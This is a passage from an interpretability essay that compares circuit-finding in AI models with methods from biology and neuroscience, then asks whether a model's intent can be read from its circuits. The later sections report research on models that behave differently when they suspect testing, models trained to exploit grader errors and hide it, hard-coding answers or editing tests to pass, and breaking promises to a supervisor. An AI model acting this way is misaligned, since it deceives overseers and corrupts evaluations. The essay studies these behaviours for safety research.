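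In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They counted a rule as good if, on new text, keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved most of the weight's benefit and removing it only there eliminated most of that benefit.

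About 10 per cent of the non-zero weights in a sparse model passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in a dense model of the same design. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15 per cent passed. Sparse training helped, but most of the non-zero weights still had no short explanation. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Does the regularity of biology carry over?

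These results come from small models, and researchers disagree about how far they will extend. John Wentworth's *Book Review* (2019), which discusses Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, gives a reason for optimism. Wentworth recalls a biologist who used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and asked an engineer to analyse it. The engineer refused because nobody had designed the circuit to be understandable. Wentworth used to view organisms and deep neural networks the same way, but Alon's book suggested otherwise. Evolution does not select for designs that people can understand, yet it has repeatedly produced a small set of them, and training might do the same.

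Part of the argument relies on network motifs. Wentworth cites 42 feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, compared with an average of 1.7 in random networks. This comparison exaggerates the excess, because random networks that keep each gene's number of connections have about seven. An excess of loops also doesn't show that evolution selected them for a function. In a dense AI model, nearly every possible connection is present, so researchers must decide which ones to ignore before they can count motifs.

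Some functions can be performed robustly by only a few designs. For example, all the three-protein wirings that adapted robustly used one of two structures. If AI models face similar constraints, they may also converge on a few designs.

But trained models face different constraints from cells and brains. A cell has to work despite random changes in the numbers of its molecules, which rules out many fragile designs. A trained model runs with the same weights every time, so it can rely on a delicate balance, such as one in which many connections outweigh a harmful one. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* notes that brains also use more energy when a computation is widespread, which favours keeping each computation in one place. A dense transformer uses the same computing power however widely it spreads a computation. Adding a penalty for connections, as weight-sparse training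 does, makes circuits smaller, which suggests that ordinary training does not favour compact ones.

Another objection is that textbooks mostly describe systems that biologists have managed to understand. Wentworth replies that any system looks like noise until someone understands it. That is a good reason not to give up on a system too early, but not evidence that a particular system has a simple explanation. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

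Haiku's addition circuit gives Wentworth's view some direct support, because its features have recognisable roles and similar connections recur across many sums. But addition is unusually easy to study. Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled several features when they had only examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a 6 and a 9 in the final digits. Researchers who study a feature related to refusing requests have no complete list of cases to check for such mistakes.

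## Do these methods give the right answer where the mechanism is already known?

Ameisen and colleagues could check every possible case for addition, but that is rarely possible. Another way to learn how often a method goes wrong is to apply it to a system that somebody already understands and see whether it gives the right answer.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002), who studied how cells die, tested biologists' methods on a radio in a thought experiment. The biologists have to repair a radio of about a hundred parts, knowing only that it should play music. They would buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One biologist would find that the radio falls silent without a certain wire, trace the wire to the aerial, and name the aerial the Most Important Component. Another would find a graphite part that the radio needs, and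 show that the radio can play without the aerial. They would argue until somebody found a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio uses.

This work would be enough to fix a radio with a burnt-out part, but not one with several adjustable parts set wrongly, because a part's setting shows neither in its appearance nor in its connections. The crab's stomach circuit poses the same problem, since the same synapses can produce different rhythms. Lazebnik argued that an engineer could fix the radio because engineers use a standard notation for circuits that includes each part's value. Biologists drew arrows between their favourite proteins and left out these values.

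### Experiments on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this test on a real processor, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, much as anatomists trace a connectome. Jonas and Kording had the resulting simulation start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a separate behaviour.

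Textbooks already explain how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by changing a number in one of a few small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit adds numbers using one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good analysis should recover at least part of this hierarchy.

The first analysis used only the wiring. An algorithm designed for connectomes sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections and positions. The types made some sense. One contained transistors that store a value, two consisted mostly of inverters (which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse), and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

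Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. In 1,560 cases all three games failed, in 200 cases two failed, and in 186 only one did. The other 1,565 transistors made no difference. (These counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Damage to a transistor could stop only Donkey Kong even if the transistor has a general function, so the results don't show that any of the 186 are specific to that game. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Damage to the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong of the three, but it would also stop any other program that subtracts.

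Recordings of activity were no more informative. The switching rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a visual neuron's firing rate might, but the examples Jonas and Kording examined have no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

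The team also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip stores the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

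Finally, the team reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real parts of the design, but recognising them requires a list of known signals, and neither explains how the chip processes information.

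These methods failed partly because they describe single transistors or averages over large areas, while most of the architecture lies in between, in gates, adders and registers. Starting a game was also a poor choice of behaviour to study, because it involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have searched for one.

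### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on a brain than on the 6502 chip, though they accept that the two differ. A small team designed the 6502, which does roughly one thing at a time and can fail when a single transistor does. Brains evolved, work in parallel and tolerate damage, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. A method might therefore work on brains and fail on chips. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of part, no randomness and far fewer modules, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it.

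The reply convincingly counters the idea that neuroscience mainly lacks data, because the team had all the data it could want. It is less convincing as a judgment of each method. Seung's correct predictions about the fly relied on the map-like arrangement of its visual system. The 6502 has no such arrangement, so an analysis that relies on it would fail on the chip and still be right about the fly. Neuroscientists should be more worried that the chip's tuned transistors, rhythms and weak correlations all resembled published findings about brains.

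Trained AI models avoid some of these differences. Nobody designs their circuits, and each unit can have thousands of inputs, but experimenters still have complete access. However, nobody knows the correct circuit of an ordinary trained model either, so researchers have built models with known circuits.

### Planting a circuit

The tool Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are a particular letter. The compiled model carries out the program exactly, so we know the right answer, but it is an unrealistic test. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition, so a method that works on it could fail on a trained model.

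Their benchmark consists of 86 small transformers that they trained to each contain a known circuit. 85 follow compiled programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2. That circuit works out which of two named people receives something.

To plant a circuit, the team assigned each step of the program to a component of the new transformer. During training, they ran the transformer on one input but replaced a component's activity with the activity it had on a second input. They made the same replacement at the corresponding step of the program and trained the transformer to give the program's answer.

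This alone is not enough, because other components can still affect the output. Suppose the program calculates 3x + 2 and the assigned component does this correctly, but two other components add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so the transformer passes every test of the assigned component, even though changing either of the other two would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced the activity of the unassigned components during training and penalised any effect on the output.

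They then tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the models. One, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal hardly matters. Another, edge attribution patching, saves time by estimating each effect from the slope, which is how much the output changes when a signal changes very slightly. This estimate can be wrong. If the output rises with a signal until the signal reaches 1 and then stays level, the slope at a signal of 2 is zero, yet removing the signal lowers the output by 1. A refined version averages the slope over the range from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the change of 2 to get the correct effect of 1.

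The results fit this explanation. ACDC and the refined version did best, with no significant difference between them, while the simple version did poorly. ACDC also clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. Earlier comparisons found these two methods about equally good, but mostly used circuits found by hand, which may be wrong.

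Even when a circuit is planted, different tests can give different answers about which components matter. When the team replaced components with their average activity, only those in the circuit affected the output. When they set components to zero, some outside the circuit also affected it. One possible reason is that training allowed outside components to contribute a constant. If a component always outputs 3, replacing its activity with the average or with its activity on another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the constant.

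The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. A method that fails on them probably cannot be trusted on a large language model, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work there.

### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

When researchers have no planted circuit to compare with, they usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness. They keep the circuit running, replace all signals from outside it with signals from another input, and measure how closely the output matches that of the full model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this score on pairs of circuits of equal size. Among circuits that four search methods found in language models, the one that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. The paper attributes such errors to the replaced signals, which put the remaining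 components in unusual conditions. The errors also occurred in pairs made by editing known circuits, so bad search methods cannot be the only cause.

A faithful circuit can also combine mechanisms that the model keeps separate. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) combined examples from two tasks that a model performs using different mechanisms. Existing methods returned a single circuit containing both mechanisms, and it was about as faithful as the circuits found for each task separately. The paper proposes grouping the examples first, then finding a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses, to be tested by checking whether their circuits behave differently.

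These problems matter more as circuit search improves. *MechRL* (2026) trained an AI agent to find circuits by removing connections, with faithfulness as the reward. After training on 12 behaviours, the agent could find circuits for new ones without a fresh search. But if the score is flawed, training also makes the agent better at finding circuits that exploit the flaw.

Most circuit research also still uses the same few tasks. Many methods need pairs of prompts that differ in the relevant detail, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) attributes the reuse of tasks to the difficulty of making such pairs.

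### Counting the explanations that pass

A score that never picked the worse circuit might still rate several circuits as equally good. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such circuits in networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

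They first ran every possible circuit in this network with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Each choice had to fit the neurons before and after it, but many combinations did. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

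A second approach starts from an algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry it out. Two of the algorithms for XOR are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Researchers test a match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether both give the same result. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

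As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first approach, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match under the second. The first approach's counts are too low because the team had to skip the denser circuits.

The numbers overstate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only assign the same algorithm to different neurons, which wouldn't matter for many purposes. The circuit test is also lenient, since a circuit that works by itself may not be the one the full network relies on. But the second approach intervenes on the full network, and two different algorithms still passed its test.

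Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Payne and Wagner's gene circuits also had fewer possible wirings when they had to do more things. Language models perform far more tasks than these toy networks, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody has shown that they do. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

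Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough, even if it isn't unique, when it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. That works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions, but if their predictions differ for an untested input, a researcher has to find out which is right before relying on either.

### Two ways to add on a clock

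A single network can have several explanations, and separately trained networks can also do the same task by different algorithms, a form of the degeneracy found in living circuits. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed this in 2023 with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2.

Networks trained on this task tend to place the numbers around a circle, with 9 at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Some then add the angles. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the clock.

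Other networks average the two positions, an algorithm they called the pizza. The point midway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 again. But the midpoint is also closer to the centre than the two numbers are, which weakens the signal. If the inputs have angles α and β, and a possible answer has angle γ, the two algorithms give that answer these scores:

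clock: cos(α + β − γ)

pizza: |cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β − γ)

Both scores are highest for the right answer. The clock's highest score is 1 for both 9 + 5 and 1 + 1, which have the same answer, 2. The pizza's highest score is 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.5 for 9 + 5. When two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre and the pizza cannot give an answer. The trained networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another.

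A researcher can tell the two algorithms apart by how the scores vary with the distance between the inputs, but not by the final answers alone or by the circles, which both algorithms use. Which algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design. Networks with ordinary attention learned the clock, while those forced to give both numbers equal attention, which amounts to averaging them, learned the pizza.

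### Parts that replace one another

Removing one component at a time is the standard way to find out what a network needs, for radios, worms and language models alike. It fails when another component takes over. Suppose component A contributes 1 to the correct answer, and component B contributes whatever is missing:

B = max(0, 1 − A)

Normally component A supplies 1 and component B supplies 0. Removing A makes B supply 1, so the answer does not change. Removing only B does not change the answer either. Single removals therefore suggest that neither component matters, but removing both eliminates the answer.

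In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found a real case of compensation in the GPT-2 circuit that Gupta and colleagues later simplified. Several attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy the right name to the output. When the team disabled all of them, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that normally do little took over. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a language model. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so a model can compensate for damage without having been damaged in training. Compensation is often incomplete, and Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that its extent varies greatly from prompt to prompt.

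Biologists have long dealt with this problem. More than four-fifths of yeast genes can be deleted, one at a time, and the yeast will still grow in a rich medium. Zhenglong Gu and colleagues estimated in 2003 that duplicate genes explain at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect. Living things can also reorganise after damage. Zebrafish with a broken *egfl7* gene develop almost normally because they make more of some related proteins, whereas fish in which researchers merely reduce the gene's activity have badly formed blood vessels. Jonas and Kording note that brains may also shift a function to another region after an injury.

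An AI model's weights do not change when a researcher removes a component, so any compensation must happen within a single run, which makes it easier to control. In the example with A and B, a researcher can measure what A normally contributes by removing it while holding B at its normal value of 0, and the answer disappears. Letting B respond instead tests whether the model can produce the answer without A. Biologists can seldom hold the rest of an organism fixed in this way, so they delete genes in pairs instead.

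### Which controls help

Removing components in combination is one useful control. Another is to compare a proposed circuit with random circuits of the same size, which serve as a null model, as rewired connectomes do. A circuit that preserves 90 per cent of a model's performance is impressive if random circuits preserve 5 per cent, but not if they preserve 85. In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues turned such comparisons into statistical tests. Circuits that researchers had built into synthetic models met their criteria, while circuits found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Random circuits are easy to beat, however, because a thorough search can find a working circuit even for a meaningless task, as Drori showed. Researchers should therefore also run the same search on a task that probably has no real circuit.

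Testing on new inputs guards against circuits that fit only the examples used to find them. The new inputs should include both typical and unusual cases. If 90 per cent of the examples use one mechanism and 10 per cent use another, a circuit that omits the second can still be right nine times out of ten. Researchers should also test the circuit with ways of removing components that they did not use in the search, because replacing a component's activity with its average can give a different result from setting it to zero.

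Repeating the training shows whether a mechanism is typical of the task or specific to one run, but not which explanation of a single network is right. It is also too expensive for the largest language models, which companies usually train only once.

### Learning from how a network is built

In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador ask what program a single cell could run to grow into a brain, rather than taking a finished network apart. The program has to fit into a genome of about one gigabyte, so it can't list every connection. If 10 billion neurons each contact 1,000 others, and naming one neuron takes about 33 bits, the list would fill about 40 terabytes, 40,000 times the size of the genome. The worm's 6,393 chemical synapses would need only about 7 kilobytes, so the argument applies to large brains. Axons would also take too long to find their targets by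 searching blindly. Kerstjens and Zador argue that such limits lead an engineer to strategies like those that real embryos use, and that we may therefore be able to recover the brain's design from how a genome must specify it. The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026) similarly attributes the rules of development to genes and much of the rest to self-organisation.

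This would explain how the wiring arises but not what it computes. Still, a short list of growth rules could greatly narrow the range of designs worth considering, as knowing about adders would have done for the chip.

The counterpart for an AI model is to study its training. A model's developers know the training program exactly and can save the weights at every stage, while no biologist has such a record for a brain. Neel Nanda and colleagues used such a record in 2023 to study a network learning modular addition. The network first memorised its examples and much later, quite suddenly, began to solve new sums. The saved weights showed that the circuit based on circles had been growing steadily before the jump, and that the network then discarded what it had memorised. This is better evidence for the circuit than the finished network alone, because the circuit also explains when the ability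 appeared.

The argument from the genome's size does not carry over to language models, however. A language model's training program is short, but the text the model learns from usually takes up far more space than its weights, so no comparable bottleneck forces the design to be simple. Knowing the training program isn't enough to determine the mechanism either, since Dhawan's 50 fly models had the same wiring, task and training method but differed in mechanism.

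## Can an AI model's intent be read from its circuits?

Developers usually find out what a model is disposed to do by testing it. That works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for unsafe or unwanted behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

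Tests of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, show how much this can distort results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the model misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Researchers then edited the model's activity, subtracting a direction that represents being in a test, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The subtraction only partly removed the model's test awareness and may have had side effects, so 8 per cent is not the true rate either.

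The essay *The Story So Far* describes the hope behind looking inside AI models, which is to find the circuits responsible for dishonesty and other bad behaviour and then redesign them.

### Intent and plans

Intent here means a lasting disposition to choose actions for their expected outcomes. A model that always flatters people has a disposition, but it has an intent only if it flatters to achieve something, such as a high rating. A model with that intent would stop flattering if it learned that flattery no longer earned high ratings.

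A standard way to write this down is to give each action a a score:

score(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) v(o)

The term p(o | a) is how likely the model thinks outcome o is if it takes action a, and v(o) is how much it values that outcome. A model with an intent tends to choose the action with the highest score. Its behaviour depends on both p and v, so behaviour alone may not reveal either. Suppose one model values only approval from the grader (the program that scores its answers in training), and another values only approval from its developers. If both models expect honesty to earn both kinds of approval, both will be honest, and no behavioural test under those conditions can tell them apart.

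A plan is much easier to find in a model's circuits than an intent. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Their attribution graphs showed that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began writing the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the second line with a different rhyme.

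*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with another method. The team trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activity at a single token in ordinary English and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description, rewarding both for accurate reconstruction. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time and some of the endings were odd.

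Both findings came from observing the model's activity and perturbing it, and nobody read the plan from the weights. The plan also lasts for only one line of verse and doesn't show what else the model would do. Similarly, a biologist might predict a worm's next turn from its neurons without learning whether the worm was looking for salt or avoiding a smell.

A description of a model's activity can mention deception when the model has no plan to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to mislead. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model had worked out 491 before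 it called the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result.

Representations at one moment can still matter for safety. The team applied the same method to 50 random tokens from each of many test transcripts and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. In ten of 16 kinds of test, they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected anything. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. The measure is good for comparing conditions, but it doesn't show how suspicious the model was. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method missed suspicion that the model had written out in full.

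### From the weights to a goal

The case for reading a lasting intent from circuits rests on four premises:

1. A model's weights determine what it does with any input.
2. A lasting goal must therefore be encoded in the weights.
3. Researchers can recognise the encoding.
4. What they recognise will hold in new situations.

The claim about weights is close to true. Together with the input, they determine the probability of every possible next token, and the model's output is sampled from those probabilities. A connectome doesn't determine an animal's behaviour in a similar way, because neuromodulators and unmeasured thresholds also affect what the animal does. But an AI agent's input includes its instructions and any notes it has kept, and these can also contain a goal. If a company tells an agent to maximise sales, the agent may pursue sales for months and stop when somebody deletes the instruction.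 The premise about goals is reasonable only for goals that persist without such instructions or notes.

Even then, "encoded" can mean two things: that changing the weights can change the goal, or that some identifiable part of the model represents the goal. Biology has clear cases where only the first is true. In the gene circuit that adapts exactly, a protein B changes at the rate B(kC − α), which pushes the output C towards α/k. If α is 2 and k is 1, the circuit returns to an output of 2 after every disturbance, as though that were its goal. No molecule or connection in the cell represents the number 2. The target is the ratio of two rates, so rates of 4 and 2 would give the same target. Someone who knows the equation can easily calculate the target, but a language model has billions of weights, and nobody has its equation in such a convenient form.

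A model may also misbehave without pursuing any goal, in which case there is no intent to read from its circuits. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study of whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being "a hot mess" and taking nonsensical actions that further no goal.

The larger gap is between a goal being in the weights and someone being able to recognise it there. Suppose a program has a hidden behaviour that a password unlocks, and it checks passwords against a hash, a scrambled version of the password that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The code determines what the program does with every input, and it contains the rule that unlocks the hidden behaviour, but someone who reads every line will not learn the password. Ordinary training probably doesn't hide anything so well, but the example shows that the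 first two premises can be true while the third is false, so the third needs its own evidence.

Evidence from biology gives little reason to assume that a model's intent can be read from its circuits. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and activity of a microprocessor, but standard methods still missed how it processes information. Researchers who correctly inferred function from the fly's wiring already knew what some nearby cells did. The equivalent for a model would be a set of features whose relation to its goals was already established. Intent also belongs to the hardest of the three levels of function, the behaviour a circuit serves. Physiologists long disputed this level even for the stretch reflex. In small trained networks, several incompatible circuits can also pass the same tests.

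### Looking for an objective that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether a hidden objective is recognisable by training one into a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 errors that reward models (AI models used as graders) supposedly share. One supposed error was favouring recipes with chocolate, and a more harmful one was penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so.

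Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, and they searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model. The result doesn't show that anyone could have found the objective from the weights alone.

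Later work suggests that the training data mattered most. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into features. The agent succeeded when the autoencoder had been trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed otherwise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who describe this work, worry that such a tool may mainly be a complicated way to search the training data.

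They repeated the audit with their method for describing activity in English, which they had trained on generic text. An agent that could read these descriptions and talk to the model could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that called this a known error of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the behaviours.

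This is the best evidence so far that researchers can recognise a planted objective in a model's activity, with some qualifications. The program that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. Descriptions of activity from a later layer often mentioned particular quirks but never reward models. An audit also counted as a success if it established that the model represents its odd behaviours as exploiting known errors, but a model could represent that without it being the reason for the behaviour. For comparison, agents that could search only the first stage of the training data often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

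One planted objective is a small sample. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and a habit of steering people into emotional attachment. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right. The table gives some of the results.

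| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behaviour | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, from many generated openings | Behaviour | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, from many generated prompts | Behaviour | 53.2% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards honesty | Activity | 22.3% |

The best tool succeeded about 87 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. These models reveal what they were trained on when they continue plain text, so the tool recovers information about the training data from their behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on conversations. Tools that read or change a model's activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the document-trained models with the weaker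 training. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone, whether the behaviour had been learned from documents or conversations.

In several failures, the agent saw relevant evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, and a sparse autoencoder found features in it for the format of programming contests. The agent saw these features but asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already suspected cheating would have known how to follow up the clue. Pushing the model towards honesty did harm in a different way, by making it confess to faults it didn't have.

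The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak investigator by current standards, and a stronger model might do more with the same tools. But the planted behaviours came from short, narrow training, which probably makes them easier to find than behaviours that develop over a full training run. Most of them are also habits rather than intents, so an agent that correctly reports that a model flatters people has not found out what purpose, if any, the flattery serves.

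### Changing what a model believes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used a perturbation to study intent. It changed the outcomes a model expects (p in the formula above) to learn about the outcomes the model values (v).

The team trained a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards one thing and that the developer's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task. Their measure is the difference in how often the copies do something, call it f:

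gap = rate of f when the grader favours it and leadership opposes it − rate of f when the preferences are swapped

The gap would be close to 100 percentage points for a model that cared only about the grader, close to −100 for one that cared only about leadership, and close to 0 for one that ignored both.

The two parties' preferences must be opposed. In early trials, the team changed only one party's preference at a time and could not identify what a model had learned to please. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favours a certain coding style, inferred that leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

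The team checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The team blames weak training of that model more than the method. This is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

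They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The late version broke it 87 per cent of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9 per cent if they said it rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points.

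To check whether the late version had simply learned more from the documents, the team also set pairs of other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, and measured the effect on coding style. Those gaps changed little during training, while the gaps that involved the grader grew. The method also showed a difference in two models trained by another group, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one, against 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, against 2.

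These findings came entirely from behaviour after a perturbation, not from reading circuits. They are more direct evidence about intent than the audits are, because the method tests whether the model acts for the sake of an outcome. But researchers have to choose which outcomes to compare, and the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed. Training that alters a belief may also alter other things, as a lifelong mutation can in a worm. A gap of zero is ambiguous, since the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

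Perturbing a model's activity can avoid the extra training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then edited the description of its activity at one token, changing "reward" to "penalty", and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The team had identified a belief from the model's activity, and the perturbation showed that the belief affected its choice. However, the result covers only one artificial prompt, and the original behaviour was sensitive to the prompt's wording.

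### New situations

Even an intent that researchers have correctly identified in tests might not guide the model's behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a disposition varies this much between contexts, finding it in one gives limited information about the others.

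An AI's behavior is hardest to test in the situations that matter most. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a genuine opportunity to go rogue successfully. Developers can't safely try such inputs, so they have to extrapolate from safe ones. That extrapolation can fail because, like the crab's degenerate circuits, two models that behave alike on safe inputs may differ on dangerous ones.

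Knowing the mechanism could make the extrapolation much safer. Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that their model would close brackets wrongly in long lists, and it did. If researchers understood how a model gets from expected outcomes to actions, they might predict its behaviour in situations they could never stage. This possibility is the strongest reason to keep looking for circuits, but nobody has described such a mechanism for a lasting goal in a large language model.

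### What researchers expect from interpretability

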